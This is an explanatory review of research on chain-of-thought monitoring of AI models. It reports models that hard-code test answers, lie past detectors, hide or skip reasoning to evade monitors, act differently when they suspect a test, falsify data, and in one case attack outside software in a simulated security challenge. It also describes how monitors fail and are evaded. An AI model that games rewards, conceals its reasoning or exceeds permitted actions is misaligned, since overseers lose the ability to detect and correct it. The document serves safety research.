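Scoring only a model's outputs can also change its reasoning because of how reinforcement learning assigns credit. A common method has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes every word of the successful attempts more likely, including the unscored reasoning. If innocent-sounding reasoning tends to come before outputs that pass, it becomes more common too. The same model also writes both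 parts, so a habit it learns in its outputs can spread to its reasoning. Zhou and Tao cite a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which the effect carried over to tasks outside the training.

An incorrect reward may be enough to make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on three tasks with no monitor in the reward. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the model compared two equally good responses and was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it was rewarded for writing programs that passed some tests and failed others. Control models received the correct reward.

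The models trained with the wrong reward learned to do what that reward favored in 87% of their answers on average, against 5% for the controls. A language-model monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of those answers. Training took 120 steps for the length task, 250 for the comparison task and 800 for the coding task. Using a much stronger monitor helped only a little, and not at all on the comparison task, because the reasoning there rarely mentioned the bias. Yan and Hewitt later raised the catch rate to 85% with a training method that gets the model to state what the reward favors.

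The 18% figure does not show a decline, because the models hardly ever misbehaved before training and there is no earlier rate to compare it with. Information about the misbehavior may never have entered their reasoning. A model can learn to write long answers without planning each one, much as the models in the earlier tests adopted a hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

Anwar and colleagues also report that monitoring got worse even when the model wasn't penalized for being flagged. With Gemma on the Lean task, the monitor's accuracy fell from 73% to 17% during training. Some of that fall occurred because the share of answers that cheated rose from 6% to 83%. The accuracy of a monitor that flagged a random 20% of answers throughout would have fallen from 77% to 30%. The measured fall was larger, so the increase in cheating doesn't fully explain it, but accuracy alone exaggerates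 how much information the reasoning lost.

### The same low score with very different behaviour

Zhou and Tao tested whether a low score from a monitor means that a model trained against it has stopped cheating. They trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Python problems where it could pass the one visible test by hard-coding the answer. Two of their monitors cut the model's reasoning off early and measured how often it already gave its eventual answer, on the theory that a hard-coded answer needs little reasoning. Before training, these monitors had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

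The team ran each monitor three times, changing only the random seed. After 120 steps, the median score was zero, the lowest possible, in all six runs. The model cheated in 9% to 16% of its answers in three of the runs and in 88% to 94% in the other three. A run without a monitor ended with 98% of answers cheating.

The penalty may therefore have worked in half of the runs, at least up to step 120, though Zhou and Tao don't claim those models would have stayed that way. Only hidden tests of the programs, not the score, could distinguish the two groups.

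A third monitor read the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It passed its test before training with an AUC of 0.78, but failed during training because the software read the activations at a different point in the text, where the score was practically zero from the first step. A developer could easily have mistaken that low score for a sign that the model wasn't cheating. In all three runs with this monitor, the model was cheating in at least 95% of its answers by the end.

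### Training that made models more honest

Some experiments have had better results, mostly with detectors that read a model's internal activations rather than its words. These experiments are still useful here because they show which conditions favour honesty.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained chat models with a lie detector influencing the reward. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth

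2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

On average, lying should therefore stop being worthwhile once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But when the models practised by generating their own answers, they lied more than 85% of the time unless the detector caught at least 70% to 75% of lies. The average is misleading because training favours the lies that get past the detector, and each of those earns a reward of 2.

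The same training produced mostly honest models when the detector was more sensitive, or when the penalty for drifting from the original, honest model was stronger. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak drift penalty led to around 90% undetected lies, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. A different training method, which uses a fixed set of answers instead of letting the model try its own, held the rate of lying below 25% for detectors of realistic quality. All three conditions limit the model's chances of finding a lie that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the sensitive detector succeeded partly because undetected lies were too rare for the model to learn that they earned more reward, and a more capable model might still learn this.

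In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained the largest reduction in cheating on coding tasks. They told Qwen3-8B to make a test file report success "by any means necessary", gave it a reward of 1 for doing so, and subtracted a penalty based on a monitor of its internal activations. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of the passing solutions cheated. With a maximum penalty of 2 or 10, 1% to 5% did, as judged by a separate language model. Honest solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, so the model was doing more honest work and not just avoiding the monitor's flags.

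Small penalties did not reduce cheating because a detected cheat still earned more reward than an honest failure. With a maximum penalty of 0.5, a cheat that the monitor was certain about earned 0.5, while an honest failure earned nothing. Cheating stayed at 81% of passing solutions over the first 120 steps.

Large penalties can also discourage honest solutions. Jiang and colleagues tested a monitor that read the model's activations after asking it whether it had been truthful. Late in the first 120 steps, honest solutions that passed earned 1 point but lost an average of about 2 to the monitor's penalty. By step 360 cheating had disappeared, but honest passes had fallen to 2% of attempts, and 90% of attempts contained no program at all. Counting only cheats would have made this version look like a complete success. Honest passes didn't decline this way when the team trained the monitor on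 better labels.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked for the features of a monitor that make a penalty work. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer without writing out its reasoning, so their language-model judges read only outputs. On a coding task where the model could replace the tests with its own, simple penalties usually failed, even though the judge had been accurate beforehand.

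They then built artificial monitors by taking the true labels and flipping a random share of them. A cheat earned 3.5 points and a flag cost 3, so against a monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating averaged

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earned an average reward of about 1.25, allowing for failures and false alarms. Artificial monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% did at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher measured accuracy. The artificial monitors' errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn, whereas a real monitor tends to repeat the same mistakes, which the model can learn during training.

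Other judges also made some of the same mistakes. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in the reward fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second language model kept as an independent check may therefore become less accurate too. More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all had scored about the same before training.

Wong and colleagues used these results to improve their monitors for two other tasks. They flagged more answers, used easier problems so that honest work earned reward more often, and chose a stronger judge. When a model could earn reward by agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses, the improved judge cut that behaviour by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model whose reward lacked this loophole. When a model could earn reward by inventing facts in biographies, a simple penalty had no effect,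 but the improved one cut the behaviour by 86 percentage points, suppressing it completely. It is not yet clear whether this would work for judges that read a chain of thought, or for models much larger than 4 billion parameters.

### How fast detection fails

Most of these failures took a few hundred training steps. In Zhou and Tao's runs with the two early-answer monitors, cheating took over between steps 40 and 96, if at all. It took over at step 54 in the run without a monitor, so the penalty didn't reliably delay it. On the coding task of Anwar and colleagues, the shift happened at about step 400.

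The number of attempts per training step varied widely. Jiang and colleagues used 8, so 240 steps were about 1,900 attempts. Wong and colleagues used 256, so their 400 steps were about 102,000. Even the smaller total is far more than the ten rewrites per story in the human experiments. But those experiments counted the attempts needed to disguise one lie, while training produces a model that can pass the monitor on new problems without further attempts.

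The difficulty of the problems and the monitor's instructions also affect how soon a model starts to cheat or mislead the monitor. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, cheating began about 70 steps later on an easier set of coding problems than on a hard one. With no monitor, cheating took over in all of the runs on the hard problems but in only 60% of those on the easy ones. When Anwar and colleagues changed the monitor's instructions in their equation task, the 7-billion-parameter model took much longer to mislead the monitor, although it eventually did so 90% of the time.

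A small amount of pressure may do little harm. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training and found no clear loss of monitorability, but it still expects that enough pressure would cause one.

### Word-based detectors in the reward

In one of the experiments, Jiang and colleagues included in the reward a detector that uses only words. It was a classifier based on TF-IDF, which scores a text by its words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts, as Loughran and McDonald's weighted score for company reports does. The classifier scored the finished program files, not the model's reasoning.

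The classifier's AUC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 at the start to 0.14 by step 240, when it usually ranked honest programs as more suspicious than cheats. It gave 339 of 344 cheats a score below 0.5, and cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions. The monitor of internal activations, which played no part in this run, still flagged 96% of the cheats, so the activations still contained evidence of cheating that was no longer in the words.

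Some simple detectors failed, but one based on 22 properties of the program files, such as whether the expected outputs appeared in the code, still had an AUC of 0.98 after 240 steps, and only 1.2% of passing solutions involved cheating. When the penalty used seven of those properties, 10.5% did at step 120. Detectors that need equally little compute can therefore differ greatly in how long they remain effective.

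Yan and Hewitt cite Skaf and colleagues (2025), who penalised particular words in models' reasoning, among the studies in which the reasoning became less informative under such pressure. The other experiments on reasoning used language-model monitors or measured when the model settled on its answer, so they provide only indirect evidence about keyword and sentiment monitors.

A keyword monitor would probably fail sooner than a language-model monitor, because it misses every plan that doesn't contain a listed word. A small change in vocabulary would be enough to escape it, whereas deleting the hacking words in the Terminal Wrench test only partly defeated a language-model monitor.

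Sentiment monitors start from a worse position, because nobody has shown that tone predicts cheating in the first place. The reward calculation gives a sense of what a weak cue would require. Suppose tone were as informative as a single dictionary cue for human lying, with d = 0.26. At the best cutoff, the monitor would flag 55% of cheats and 45% of honest attempts. To make honest work pay better than cheating in the example at the start of this section, the penalty would have to be at least

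0.6/(0.552 − 0.448) = 5.8

At that level, honest work and cheating would both average about −2.2 points. A model could score higher by submitting nothing, provided the monitor didn't flag an empty attempt, so training would favor giving up even before the model had learned anything about the monitor.

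## How far models can change their reasoning when asked

Researchers can also leave monitors out of the reward, tell a model how its reasoning should look, and check whether it complies. This is the closest AI equivalent to coaching a human liar. Liars who had only read about a cue often failed to use it, and AI models in early 2026 did no better at following instructions about their reasoning.

### The CoT-Control test

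OpenAI published a chain-of-thought (CoT) test called CoT-Control in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. The problems range from science questions to software repairs. The instruction might be to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, use only lowercase letters, or add a given word to every sentence. A model that follows the instruction only in its final answer fails. The score is the share of reasoning texts that comply.

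The ban on certain words is most relevant to word-based detectors, because a model that can leave out any listed word could pass a keyword monitor. Writing only in lowercase wouldn't hide anything from a competent monitor, but doing so throughout a text takes a similar kind of control. None of OpenAI's examples concerns tone, so the test is only indirect evidence about sentiment monitors.

The 13 models in the first round scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they hadn't misunderstood the task.

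In two families of open models, larger models complied somewhat more often, but the gains shrank at the largest sizes. Models complied less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce compliance, which helps people who monitor the models. The compliance score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics problems.

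Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised compliance slightly but noticeably. OpenAI also ran an automated search for prompts that would increase compliance. The prompts it found raised compliance on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

OpenAI concluded, with several reservations, that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. The ideal test would measure whether a model that already pursues a harmful goal can shape its reasoning to avoid detection. CoT-Control measures whether a model obeys a user's harmless request, which could be easier or harder than avoiding detection. Models also control some features of their reasoning better than others, so a different set of instructions might give a different score. A low score doesn't guarantee that monitoring works, because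 reasoning can become uninformative in other ways, for example when training rewards the model for passing a monitor. OpenAI also didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

### Six months later

Models' measured control over their reasoning later increased. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares Astra with two earlier models on the same test. Because long texts are harder to control, OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write).

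The last column of the table comes from a calculation that helps interpret the scores. Suppose a text of this length has about 50 sentences, all of which must obey the instruction, and each does so independently with probability p. The whole text then complies with probability p⁵⁰.

| Model | Texts that complied | Implied success per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 96.4% |
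| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 99.0% |

On this reading, the failure rate per sentence fell from about 8% to 4% and then to 1%. The jump to 60.9% looks sudden partly because one failed sentence makes the whole text fail, so steady improvement per sentence has little effect on the score until failures become rare.

By the same calculation, a model that complies in 99% of sentences would comply throughout a 500-sentence text less than 1% of the time, so longer texts help a monitor. This probably underestimates Astra, because OpenAI also describes it writing very long reasoning that satisfies complicated constraints, which would be nearly impossible if its slips were independent.

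The March scores are averages over texts of all lengths, so the old maximum of 15.4% isn't directly comparable with 60.9%. The comparison between the three OpenAI models is fairer. It covers only question-answering tasks, but OpenAI found that results on these correlate closely with results on the full test, and Astra led on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, while OLMo's fell, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of the reward was based directly on the reasoning, which would rule out the kind of pressure that damaged monitoring in the training experiments. It is also quite confident that architectural changes don't account for the difference. As Astra's controllability rose, it also became better at solving problems without writing any reasoning.

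It makes sense that these two abilities would grow together. A model that needs its reasoning text to do a calculation has to write down the intermediate results, and an odd instruction about wording interferes with that. A model that can reach the answer without the text can write it in any form. One CoT-Control instruction is not to reason about the question at all. When OpenAI paired it with a trivia question, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the question anyway, while Astra wrote about something else and still answered correctly. Trivia is an easy case because recalling a name requires no intermediate steps.

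### What makes reasoning easier to control or to skip

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published a broader study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text generated by other models affected controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, which they used as proxies for monitorability.

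Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its usual measure of success is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

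Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without written reasoning, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. This doesn't contradict the OLMo result, because reinforcement learning may not always have that effect. OLMo may have become less controllable simply because training on mathematics made its reasoning longer, but OpenAI's summary of the March test doesn't include enough information to tell.

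The link with perplexity is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because doing so makes models generally more capable. If the same progress lets models skip written reasoning, monitors will lose evidence even if no developer rewards a model for passing a monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence that the correlation is strong. The post also cites press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers several times and so does more processing per token. If the reports are right, this may partly explain how Astra can work without writing, though OpenAI doubts that it explains the increase in controllability.

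Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can drop certain words when asked may never drop them unprompted. They still expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

### Work that needs no words

A coached liar still has to say something an assessor can examine, but a model that needs no written reasoning can leave a monitor with no text to check. Neither an updated keyword list nor a more capable monitor would help with that. If a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour when the model writes out a plan and none when the text is empty, it catches 81% overall when one text in ten is empty and 45% when half are.

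Researchers measure how well a model can solve tasks without writing any reasoning by its time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its measurements in December 2026, alongside *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier reached 6 minutes at most.

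*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result on a wider set of tasks. The team instructed Astra to answer immediately on 37 benchmarks covering science, puzzles, programming and other subjects. They estimated that its time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Accuracy on competition mathematics without written reasoning rose from 39% to 77%. The team's earlier paper, *Think Fast*, used data up to April 2026 to forecast horizons of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

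The estimate depends heavily on one assumption. Astra got at least 98% of the answers right on ten of the benchmarks, so the tests contained too few tasks that were hard enough to show where its ability ends. The curve fitted to the real data put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with practically no upper limit. The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks taking people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. For tasks that take a person t minutes, the new curve gives a success rate of about

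1/(1 + (t/18.7)^0.55)

One reader asked why the team assumed zeros when its own curve had predicted something else. The team replied that a curve fitted to tests a model has nearly mastered isn't informative either, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku (31%). The central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks. The 16 benchmarks that allowed separate estimates had a median horizon of two or three minutes, no longer than GPT-5.5's overall figure. However, that median leaves out the tests on which Astra did best.

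The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt it was large. AISI's figures, which come from tests on mathematics alone, imply that the horizon grew at least sixfold.

People disagree about how much a half-hour horizon matters for safety. One reader of the estimate argued that a few minutes of unwritten planning would be enough for a model to consider escaping and pick harmless-looking first steps, and that it could repeat this many times during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short to plan an ambitious project or get past good monitors, provided that AI companies are moderately competent. On the fitted curve, success is 80% for tasks of about a minute and a half and 26% for two-hour tasks, so a plan with many long steps would probably fail at some step. This gives the second view some support, but nobody has shown that the horizon for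 solving mathematics problems matches the horizon for planning.

### What monitors lose in ordinary use

OpenAI has measured how accurately monitors judge a model's behavior when nobody asks the model to change its reasoning. In tests for the system card, a monitor read the model's reasoning, its actions or both, and answered a question about what the model had done, such as whether it had tried to cheat. OpenAI then compared the answers with known facts about each run.

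A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most text lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote none or almost none. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, the gap largely closed in three tests, including one with impossible coding tasks. This fits with *Monitoring Monitorability*, which found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

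In two other tests, the gap remained even between long texts. One test added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning seemed to argue for them independently, much as earlier models had adopted hinted answers without mentioning the hint. So Astra's reasoning contains less evidence mainly because it is shorter, and occasionally because it omits what influenced the answer.

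Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the opinion or hint that had influenced them. Quirks of the tests, such as the monitor wrongly suspecting honest runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, also inflated the improvement. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra, so the more revealing actions didn't make up for the words missing from its reasoning.

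When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, Astra evaded those given only its reasoning more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but a sensitive monitor that was also given its actions caught nearly every attempt. AISI likewise found that recent models evaded a monitor given only their actions more often than earlier models did.

AISI's measurements of controllability are consistent with OpenAI's. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI stresses that the models were following explicit instructions, and it has no figures on how often they leave content out in normal use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. In May 2026,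 AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to identify how oversight might degrade. By December, Taylor and colleagues had test results showing some of that degradation.

### Whether models suspect a test

A model that can change its reasoning on request might also change it when it suspects that someone is watching. In March, telling models about a monitor only slightly affected their control over their reasoning. In September, OpenAI found that telling Astra about a monitor could make its reasoning disproportionately short.

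Outside such experiments, nobody tells the model whether it is being tested. Researchers search its reasoning for remarks about being tested and report how often these occur. The table gives some recent rates. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons. Apollo Research tests models for deception.

| Test | Model | Runs with stated suspicion | Largest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
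| OpenAI, simulated office coding | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% | × 1.03 |
| OpenAI, simulated office coding | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | × 1.11 |
| Apollo Research, very high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | × 1.4 |
| Apollo Research, very high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | × 1.7 |
| Apollo Research, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% | × 2.0 |
| AISI, before release | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 96% | × 25 |

The rates depend on the test as well as the model. OpenAI's simulation replayed real requests from its own staff, while Apollo built scenarios to tempt a model into deception, and such scenarios are more likely to look like tests. The figure for Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, comes from the same news report as AISI's other results.

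The last column shows how much suspicion could distort a measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it states a suspicion in a share s of runs, and misbehaves in a share m of all runs, then its rate of misbehaviour in the unsuspecting runs is

m/(1 − s)

For example, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, or 0.17%. If Astra had stated a suspicion in half of the runs and never falsified data in that half, the rate in the other half would be about 0.34%, still far below the 36% that Apollo found for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a model stated a suspicion in 96% of runs, a test could miss nearly all of its normal misbehaviour.

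Apollo concluded that, with so much stated suspicion and only a few days for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Its caution is justified, because the correction also relies on the model's words and assumes that a model always writes down its suspicions. A model that can solve a hard mathematics problem without writing anything could presumably also notice that a scenario looks artificial without writing that down.

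### Stating a suspicion and acting on it

A model may write that it is probably being tested and then do what it would have done anyway, so OpenAI counts verbalized metagaming separately from oversight gaming. Verbalized metagaming is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the test result less meaningful.

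An agent whose command has just been blocked may remark that this looks like a test, then ask the user for permission. The remark makes no difference if the agent asks because the command is risky. But if it asks only because it expects a grader to check, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of what it would do without a grader.

To separate the two, OpenAI has another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the reasoning and judge whether the behaviour followed from the awareness. OpenAI concedes that this judgement doesn't establish causation. It is based only on the reasons the model wrote down, which may not be the real ones. A stronger test would give the model the same task with and without signs of an evaluation and compare its behaviour.

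In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across 54,218 tasks. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had voiced a suspicion, so stated suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra tends to write shorter ones. Some of the reduction could be due to misbehaviour that didn't appear in the text.

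Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs without instructions on whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects. In its reasoning, it often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. The result is much weaker evidence of real-world danger if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, but AISI couldn't tell whether it does. In earlier security incidents, other developers' models had stated that real parts of their environment were simulated, and had then gone beyond what they were allowed to do.

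## Keeping monitors out of training and restoring informative reasoning

If penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals leaves monitors with less evidence, the obvious remedy is to stop penalising it. Some researchers go further and reward models for writing reasoning that makes their outputs easier to predict.

### The case for leaving reasoning unrewarded

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, describes how developers train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer. The reasoning affects the reward only by helping or hurting that answer. Training can therefore discourage harmful answers without discouraging the model from writing down an intention to give one.

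On hard tasks, a model may also have to write down intermediate results, because a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. On easier tasks, it may write out its plan only from habit, and a penalty could remove that habit. Even on hard tasks, the text might include only the harmless part of the reasoning.

Developers who leave the reasoning alone give up a training signal that sometimes works. Baker and colleagues found that a little training against a monitor made agents more capable and better behaved, before the agents began to disguise their cheating. They call the loss from forgoing this training a "monitorability tax".

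Korbak and colleagues want developers to test monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train and release, rather than follow an absolute ban. A developer whose model became harder to monitor might return to an earlier version. But if rewarding good reasoning made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor, the developer might reasonably accept the loss.

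### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives much the same rationale for not penalizing reasoning. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released scoring code and most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had become harder to monitor in some respects, partly because its reasoning was shorter, and said it planned to look for remedies. By September, OpenAI had called monitorability a core goal of its research and, in the same document, reported a further decline for GPT-6 Astra.

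Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company tries to keep its monitors independent. Anthropic doesn't train directly against the monitors it uses during training or after release. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff build a separate test that reproduces it and try out fixes on that test. They take the training data for the fix from material outside that test. They can then use the original monitor to check whether the fix worked.

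Anthropic also tested whether feedback from the training monitor could help a model hide cheating. It had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheating that the monitor reliably caught. When the model had one attempt and no feedback, the monitor still detected every tested cheat often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cheats fell below that threshold. As with Llama's rewritten lies, the extra attempts alone may explain part of the difference.

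### Reasoning graded by mistake

A policy of not rewarding reasoning protects that reasoning only if the training software implements the policy correctly. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, it disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a few science and mathematics environments. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* counts this as at least the company's second independent incident.

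Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, models try to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When the reasoning was long, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. It is also much more capable than those models, so the increase may have had nothing to do with the error. On mathematics problems, replacing its reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance, which suggests that it wasn't storing information in peculiar wording. However, this test can't detect information that the model left out of its reasoning.

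OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded its models' reasoning after building a tool to search its training runs for such grading. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw OpenAI's account before publication, describes the evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.

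Redwood Research's reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused. What remains is mostly about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only for those. The share of all attempts with a lower reward would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by a slip.) Average scores would hardly move, yet the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed statements of this kind at perhaps 3%.

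Weak pressure can add up because commercial training runs are large. The review's guess is that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of those were graded, and access to the reasoning changed the grader's scores by at most 1%, the pressure would equal that of fully grading up to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of its experiments used more graded samples than any of the affected models had, and the amounts tested weren't enough to change several properties of the reasoning. Rare admissions might change faster or slower, though, and the experiments didn't target them.

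Fixing the software doesn't necessarily undo the effects. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could inherit disguised reasoning if developers train them on text from affected ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves been trained on transcripts from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

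### Pressure that remains without a monitor in the reward

Developers still have to reward outputs, and those rewards can also affect the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* offers two mitigations that improved both monitorability and task performance over ordinary training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers sometimes made reasoning easier to monitor, apparently because the model settled into narrower, more predictable patterns. The improvement was negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and allowing longer texts during training could reduce it.

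Developers also choose between models partly by what monitors find. If they train eight versions and release the one with the fewest flags, they may be choosing the one whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a reward. Choosing one of eight versions conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while a monitor's yes-or-no verdict in the reward can convey up to one bit per attempt, over thousands of attempts. But developers make such choices repeatedly. Korbak and colleagues point out that using a monitor to find and repair flaws in training tasks could have a similar effect, since the cheats it misses remain possible in the next run.

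### Rewarding reasoning for carrying information

Protecting reasoning from further pressure can't restore evidence that has already disappeared from it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to restore it by training models to write reasoning that has more mutual information with their outputs. The reward uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

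Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt X, reasoning Z and output O, it is

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts at a problem. Someone who has read only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about whether the model will cheat on the next attempt. If the reasoning always shows whether the model will cheat, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reasoning indicates this correctly 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If honest and cheating attempts have the same kind of reasoning, the mutual information is zero.

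To turn this into a reward, the team has the model attempt each problem several times. They calculate the probability of an output after its own reasoning and compare it with the average probability of the same output after all n reasoning texts:

reward = (1/length) × [ln P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three other texts. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98. If the answer were equally probable after all four texts, the reward would be zero. The team caps the reward at the level reached by the top quarter of attempts, so training concentrates on the less informative attempts.

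A high score doesn't guarantee that the words mean what they seem to mean. If harmless-sounding reasoning always came before a cheat and guilty-sounding reasoning always came before honest work, the mutual information would still be 1 bit. The team therefore limits how far the model's outputs after a given reasoning text can drift from what the starting model would output after the same text. This makes it harder, but not impossible, for the model to develop a private code.

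### Results on models with damaged reasoning

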